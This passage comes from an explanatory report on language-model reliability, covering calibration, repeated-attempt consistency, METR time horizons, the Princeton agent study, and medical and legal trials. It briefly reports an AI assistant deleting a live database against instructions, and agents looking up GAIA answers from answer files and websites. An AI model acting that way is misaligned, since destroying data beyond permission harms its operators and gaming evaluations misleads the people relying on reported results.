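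This derivation shows that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much hallucination they cause. That depends on how much developers train models to do well on these tests. Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive directly, if the checker gives no reward for either an error or "I don't know". But developers can penalise errors in training even if public tests don't penalise them. In a post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI claims that GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, but if it is right, developers can reduce hallucinations while most tests still reward guessing.

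### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam ask each model to give a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer. They then group answers with similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that are right. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 30% are right, and 40 answers at 50%, of which 20% are right. The gaps are 60 and 30 points. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

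√(0.6 × 60² + 0.4 × 30²) ≈ 50

The table has results for models from 2024 to 2026. Results up to GPT-5 come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the later ones are on the leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists those later models by name. The last column shows the error each model would have if it gave 100% confidence to every answer, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

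| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Calibration errors have fallen a lot since GPT-4o, partly because accuracy has risen. A model that always reports 100% confidence becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 is only slightly lower than it would have been if the model had reported 100% confidence in every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro had a clearly lower error at about the same accuracy.

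Models have made more progress since. In late November 2026, the most accurate entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scored 54.8% with a calibration error of 39, and the next scored 46.5% with an error of 20. If the second model had always been certain of its answers, its error would have been 53.5. But calibration doesn't improve steadily with newer or more accurate models. In August 2025, the leaderboard already included an entry with an accuracy of only 20% and an error of 34, which is lower than that of the most accurate entry in November 2026.

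### Why the exam exaggerates overconfidence

The exam includes only questions that leading models failed. This lowered scores and also makes models look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 draft questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. The organisers discard those 800 and keep the 200 it got wrong. On the finished exam, the model still answers at 80% confidence but gets every question wrong, so its calibration error is 80 percentage points.

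The effect is strongest for the models that the organisers used to select questions. It is probably weaker for models released later, but it doesn't disappear, because models with similar training data tend to make similar mistakes. If a new model is normally right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, but gets only 40% of the selected questions right at that confidence, its calibration error on them will be 40 percentage points.

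Mistakes in the answer key can also raise a model's measured calibration error, because a confident, correct answer may be marked wrong. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported only about half of the 321 chemistry and biology answers that FutureHouse reviewed, while about 20% depended on interpretation. If 10% of the answers in a key were wrong, a model that was certain and right on every question would still have a measured calibration error of about 10 percentage points.

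So a calibration error of 51 on this exam doesn't mean that a model's confidence is off by 51 points in ordinary use. Still, selection doesn't fully excuse the calibration error, because a careful respondent should notice that some questions are obscure, such as the one about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Comparing models on the same questions is also useful. Selection might explain some of the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, if Gemini's mistakes are more like those of the older models, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

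### How often do models decline?

Calibration errors measure the confidence a model gives when asked. They don't show whether the model would decline to answer a question in an ordinary conversation. Comparable figures on how often 2026 models decline are much harder to find, probably because most tests give no credit for declining.

The closest measure is HiL-Bench, which tests whether AI agents notice that a task is missing information and ask a useful question about it. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first with a score of 79.7, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. These scores suggest that leading models often notice gaps but still miss many. But noticing that a user hasn't specified something is different from noticing that one doesn't know a fact, so a model that asks which of two files to edit could still make up someone's date of birth.

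### Why calibration is not enough

Even a perfectly calibrated model may give a user no help in finding its errors. Two imaginary models, both perfectly calibrated, each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The user has time to check 20 answers, starting with the least confident.

| Model | Stated confidence | Errors found in 20 checks | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% on all 100 answers | about 4 | about 16 |
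| Q | 95% on 80 answers, 20% on 20 answers | 16 | 4 |

Model P's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so a user can only pick answers to check at random, whereas model Q's confidence shows where most of the errors are.

The scoring rule with penalties can't make up for this. At t = 0.75, model P answers everything, because 80% is above the threshold, and scores 80 − 20 × 3 = 20. Model Q declines the 20 questions it is unsure about and scores 76 − 4 × 3 = 64. If the threshold rises to 0.9, model P declines everything and scores 0, while model Q scores 40. Both models follow the rule perfectly at each threshold, so the rule's usefulness depends on how well a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

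Calibration is also the easier of the two to fix from outside the model. If a model gives 95% confidence to everything and is right 80% of the time, software can replace every 95% with 80%, much as some forecasting systems correct their probabilities. This produces model P. The user then knows that one answer in five is wrong, but not which answers.

The results on Humanity's Last Exam have the same weakness. A model that answers 46% of the questions correctly could get a calibration error of about zero by giving 46% confidence to every answer. A low calibration error on the leaderboard therefore does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. Researchers at Princeton found that calibration had improved in newer models, but discrimination had not improved consistently.

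## How often does a model that can do a task fail to do it?

A model that can't recognise its own mistakes may make them every time it tries a task, or only sometimes. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, usually gives a model six attempts at each of its software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it failed at least once on about half of the tasks it could do.

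### At least once, or every time

This difference shows up in pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks, so two models with the same accuracy can score very differently on both measures. Suppose model S always fails the same tenth of its tasks and always completes the rest, while model R has a one in ten chance of failing on each attempt at any task.

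| Model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (same failures every time) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| R (random failures) | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

Model R is better when a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can recognise a good attempt. Model R can keep trying until one attempt passes, which wouldn't help model S. Even without a checker, taking the majority of three yes-or-no answers would raise model R's accuracy to 97%. Model S is better for someone who needs the same tasks done every day and can learn which ones not to give it.

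GPT-5 was somewhere between the two. It succeeded on all six attempts at a third of those two-hour tasks. If every attempt had been a coin flip, it would have done so on only one task in 64.

### The same question ten times

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues measured this kind of variation on questions about research findings. They took 719 hypotheses from papers in marketing and management journals, asked ChatGPT whether the research supported each one, and repeated each question ten times in identical words. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports the results:

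| | Mid-2024 (ChatGPT-3.5) | Mid-2025 (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses with all ten answers right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Cicek emphasises the inconsistency, and in several cases the ten answers split five to five. But GPT-5 mini's mistakes fell mostly on the same hypotheses. It answered 72.9% of the hypotheses correctly all ten times, whereas with random mistakes it would have done so for only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Only about a quarter of its answers on the remaining 27.1% were right, so taking the majority of ten answers would have left many of the mistakes uncorrected.

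GPT-5 mini's low accuracy on unsupported hypotheses, 16.4%, is a more serious problem. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always said "yes" would have scored at least 76% and been perfectly consistent. The study therefore provides little evidence that the model could judge these hypotheses at all, and asking it again would not have revealed the problem. Both models are also small or old by late 2026 standards.

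### When errors compound

Small error rates compound over a long task, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 100 independent steps right. For a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task. In much real work, a model can notice a mistake and fix it. A programmer's first draft often doesn't run, for example, but this rarely matters because the error message shows where to look. Suppose the model still gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes. About one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, and the chance of completing the task rises from 37% to about 90%.

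A model can recover from a mistake only if the mistake is visible and reversible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Noticing a mistake like that afterwards may not help much.

Errors may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If a model misunderstands the task at the start, it may get every later step wrong for the same reason. Its mistakes would then be concentrated in fewer attempts, so it could succeed more than 37% of the time even without correcting any of them.

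### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It is a measure of task difficulty rather than of the model's working time, which is usually much shorter than the expert's.

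In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It didn't give an exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. The model's 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. GPT-5 had a proportionally similar gap, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

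These figures don't fit the simplest version of compounding errors, in which a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of human work. Its chance of success on a task of length t would then be e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of mistakes, and its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about 78 minutes, but METR measured 137 minutes. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of three hours would imply a 50% horizon of about nine hours, but the measured figure is at least 16 hours.

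So models succeeded on long tasks more often than their success on short tasks would predict if they made mistakes at a constant rate. They could be recovering from some of their mistakes. Another possible explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model may fail some short tasks every time and still succeed on some long ones. GPT-5's results on the two-hour tasks suggest that this variation is at least part of the reason.

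For someone who needs a model to succeed almost every time, a 99% horizon would be more useful than either figure. METR doesn't report one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but this is far beyond those two points, and the curve's shape may be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Where difficulty barely changes with length, a small change in a model's success rate can change its 80% horizon a lot.

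The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It would change a model's 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor, so the ratio between them is probably more reliable than either number. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

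Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR's newer study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially on some measures but were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

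Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly. He cites OpenAI's data on internal research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much less from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The evidence covers only one company over a few months, but it comes from the kind of work people want models to do.

### Humanity's First Exam

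METR's tasks are long and hard, but models also fail short, easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026 to measure how consistently models get such tasks right. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 20 categories, including arithmetic, following rules, common sense and reading pictures. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

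The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. To pass a family on the strictest measure, family pass^4, a model has to answer all four versions correctly on every attempt. The researchers tested 18 models from several leading companies.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the corresponding measure of whether a model can succeed given several tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. One of the weaker models scored 18.6% on family pass^4, although it could nearly always succeed given several tries.

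If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop from 97% to 86% therefore mostly shows how a 3% error rate adds up for someone who needs several right answers, rather than a weakness that the single-attempt score missed. The weakest models almost always succeed within a few tries but rarely succeed every time, so one success is very poor evidence that the next attempt will work.

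Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with text and symbols, which makes sense because a model that has misread a picture can reason correctly from the wrong facts. The results therefore measure how well models see more than how well they draw conclusions. But either kind of mistake can give the wrong total to someone who gives a model a photograph of a form.

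The exam doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers started from failures that people had shared on social media. Each family began with a "seed" prompt that at least one of five models had to fail at least once in four attempts. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A seed also had to be simple, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

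As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing questions that models fail makes the models look worse. Suppose researchers write 1,000 easy questions. A model always answers 950 of them correctly and fails each of the other 50 on a quarter of its attempts, so its overall failure rate is 1.25%. If the researchers keep only the questions that the model fails at least once in four attempts, they will keep about 34, and the model's failure rate on those will be 25%. The size of the effect on the real exam is hard to estimate, because it used five models and added three related versions of each seed. But the best models failed only 2% to 4% of attempts even on these prompts, and they probably fail less often on ordinary questions of the same difficulty.

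The exam's central finding is that models sometimes fail tasks they are clearly able to do. The selection of tasks doesn't undermine this finding, even though some people would fail them too. The researchers describe the tasks only as ones that a majority of people can complete, and a tired person counting steaming mugs in a hurry might not score 100% either.

### The Princeton reliability study

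Rabanser and colleagues studied AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They divide reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
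| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

The February 2026 version of the study covered 14 models, and the current one covers 15, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. They also attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from a second benchmark, τ-bench, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors.

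Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

In tests on τ-bench and GAIA, agents' reliability rose more slowly than their accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. They coped well with broken tools, but many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

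The original study had an error in one of its main formulas. Outcome consistency should be 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five should fall somewhere in between. But the original formula divided an estimate of the variance that was slightly too large for this purpose by the greatest variance possible at that success rate. For four successes in five, this gave

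1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25

and the researchers set negative scores to zero. Any task with even one different outcome therefore scored zero, the same as a coin flip. The corrected formula is

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. Four successes in five now score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

The correction made agents look considerably more consistent. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the February version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. In late November 2026, scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers had also changed the set of models, but the new formula can only raise a score. The study's current figures for outcome consistency are better to cite than the earlier ones.

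The researchers also found that agents could look up the answers to GAIA tasks. Agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host them. The researchers have since blocked these routes. They also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet, which would make an agent look perfectly consistent on those tasks.

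The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and its 26 airline tasks are too few to support broad conclusions about customer service. A language model judged the safety violations, so those scores depend on how reliable that model is.

### Is reliability separate from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically mean higher reliability. They use accuracy to describe how often an agent fails and reliability to describe how it fails. This distinction can be useful when two models have the same accuracy, as models S and R do. Model S gets a perfect outcome consistency score, but model R would score about 0.64 over many attempts.

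But an agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard completed 16.7% of its tasks and the most accurate completed 80.0%, yet their outcome consistency scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.85. If reliability means the probability of acceptable performance, the more accurate agent is far more reliable.

The robustness scores have a similar problem because they compare an agent only with itself. Suppose one agent completes 50% of tasks normally and 45% with reworded instructions, while its successor completes 80% and 72%. Both have a robustness score of 0.9, even though the successor's success rate with reworded instructions is 27 percentage points higher.

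Accuracy also affects some of the metrics. An agent that is right 95% of the time can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81, because it has too few failures to vary much. Predictability counts for a third of the overall reliability score and is based on the Brier score, so an agent that always reports complete confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

This makes the gap between reliability and accuracy hard to interpret. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has an accuracy of 80.0% and an overall reliability of 0.85, compared with 16.7% and 0.69 for the least accurate. It therefore has about three-quarters fewer failures, while its distance from a perfect reliability score is about half as large. Reliability still improves less by this comparison, but the difference is less dramatic than in the raw scores.

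The researchers acknowledge several ways they could be wrong. Reliability in their sense may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since people might tolerate unpredictable failures if they are very rare. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before this happened, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They also note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

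The twelve metrics are more useful separately than as one score, because different kinds of failure need different remedies. If an agent fails at random, it may be worth running it several times and adding a checker, but tasks it fails every time should go to a person. A company considering an agent for refund requests could run a sample of its own requests several times each, in its customers' wording, rather than rely on the overall score. It could then count how many requests the agent handles correctly every time, which gives no credit for failing consistently.

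## What happens when people rely on these models in medicine, law and public services?

In medicine, law and public services, a person often decides what to tell the model, which suggestions to accept and how much to check. The result then depends on the person as well as the model, so a good score for the model alone may not predict it well. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have run randomised experiments with people who use the models.

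### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. The ten scenarios covered conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose a level of care on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

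The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. These are the results for the models alone, along with how often they mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant:

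| Model | Right level of care, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the model users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

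### Where the information was lost

Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

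The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from about 95% to 34% probably overstates how much accuracy was lost in the conversations. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that lists many possibilities has an advantage over a person who names one or two. The gap was smaller for the level of care, where the models alone averaged 56% and participants overall 43%. Even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care in over 40% of cases.

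The participants weren't ill, and the models are now old. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which would help with incomplete descriptions, but users would still have to choose among the suggestions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether models' higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results for users.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 exam questions about the medical conditions in the users' scenarios, and the models mostly passed. But in several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

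They also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on exam questions and simulated patients would therefore have missed the problem.

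### Diagnosis from partial information

A patient at home has no laboratory results, so a medical chatbot often has to work from little information. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from an online medical manual, revealing each case in stages. The models had to list the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which now have successors.

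The models did best on the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, every model reached a correct final diagnosis over 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. They did worse at choosing tests and worst at the differential diagnosis, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question offers ten possible diagnoses, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right on only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of its attempts and fail on the other 80%.

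When answers can earn partial credit, the models still do worse at early diagnosis, but the gap is smaller. By this measure, their accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on the differential diagnosis than on the final one, and their overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%.

Rao and colleagues also propose a score, PrIME-LLM, which plots a model's accuracy in five categories on a five-sided chart and measures the area inside. They say this reveals differences that overall accuracy hides, but the score ranked the models almost exactly as overall accuracy did. Squaring alone spreads the scores out, since a model with the same accuracy in every category gets the square of that accuracy, so 80% becomes 0.64 and 90% becomes 0.81.

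The researchers switched off web search, as well as reasoning wherever a model had a setting for it, so the results are a poor guide to the models' best performance. On the other hand, the cases are public, so some may have been in the training data. The study did not compare the models with doctors, who would also find it harder to list every plausible diagnosis than to name the right one at the end.

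### Familiar dilemmas with changed facts

A patient's case can also resemble a famous one but differ in an important detail. *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Shelly Soffer and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, July 2025) tested this with altered versions of well-known puzzles and ethical dilemmas. The study ran each question ten times on seven models, according to the passage that Mind Matters (2025) quotes.

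In one puzzle, a boy's father has died in an accident, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The usual answer is that the surgeon is his mother. When researchers changed the story to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. In another case, a family had already agreed to a blood transfusion for a child, but some models recommended overriding a refusal that no longer existed.

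MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reports that the models sometimes missed such changes and gave the well-known answer. The study included o1, which reasons before answering, so this kind of reasoning did not always prevent the mistake. Mount Sinai, the health system whose medical school led the study, compares the mistake to fast, intuitive thinking in people.

GPT-4 showed the same weakness when the rules of arithmetic or chess were changed. The researchers chose puzzles with strong familiar answers, so the results can't show how often this mistake happens with ordinary patients. But the mistake is dangerous because the answer is fluent and would have been right for the better-known case. A reader who knows that case may also miss the change.

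### An AI check on clinicians' decisions

Doctors should be better than patients at judging medical advice, but Bean and colleagues cite a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that access to a language model did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning.

The most favourable evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it.

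*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. In the main part of the study, clinical officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

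The tool needed a lot of support from managers to have this effect. In the first month, clinical officers often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached staff and showed them how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues'.

The study did not find a significant difference in how patients felt. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Only about 40% of patients answered the calls, and their answers may be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

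OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda. The independent ratings offer some protection against bias, though OpenAI chose the raters. The raters also often disagreed, and when two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there had been an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

### A trial with patient outcomes

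A later trial of the same tool, AI Consult, used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They followed over 9,000 patients for 14 days, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed.

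Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjusted result can favor the tool when the raw percentages don't, for the same reason as in the kidney-stone table. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it.

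The difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the range included an increase of one per 1,000. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool.

A tool with a small average effect can still make a large difference to a few patients. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's condition that she "would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A few such cases would hardly change the average among thousands of patients with mostly minor illnesses. But accounts like hers can't be used to estimate how often the tool helps, because clinicians are more likely to remember its successes.

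The headline of the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is more positive than the trial's main result because it relies on other measures. Experts who read 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinical officer had used the tool. But the trial found no improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. According to the announcement, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research supported the trial through its biomedical research centre in Birmingham. Three authors work for Penda.

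The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about the alerts were unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, the usual mistake was probably to ignore some or all of it.

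### Better notes without better care

Both Kenyan studies found larger benefits in clinicians' notes than in patients' health. The studies may have been too small or too short to detect the health benefits, or the tool may improve the notes more than the care. It checks the notes and prompts clinicians to add missing details, and in the first study clinical officers wrote about 600 characters per visit with the tool, compared with 490 without it.

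*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly at two clinics in Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Other doctors rated some of the plans from the written records alone.

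The doctors who had only the records preferred the plans revised with the model's help, but those who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The model's advice led health workers to drop laboratory tests for malaria that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary ones for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

Health workers said the feedback was helpful, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But they followed only about a third of the recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Missing information was only part of the problem, because giving the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded improved its feedback only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

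The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, funded by the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. It covered 660 visits, and on-site doctors gave blinded ratings for 491 of them. Its results may not apply to other models or to staff with more training. Still, they are a good reason to treat the error reductions in the first Kenyan study with caution, because those were also based on ratings by doctors who had only the notes.

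### Legal research tools

Lawyers can look up a case that a model cites, so legal research might seem safer than medical advice. Several companies sell tools that search a database of legal documents, then use a language model to write an answer from them. One advertised legal citations free of hallucinations.

Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim with colleagues at Stanford. They found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without such a database. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it described the law incorrectly or cited a source that did not support the claim, so a rate of 17% doesn't mean that 17% of the cited cases were invented.

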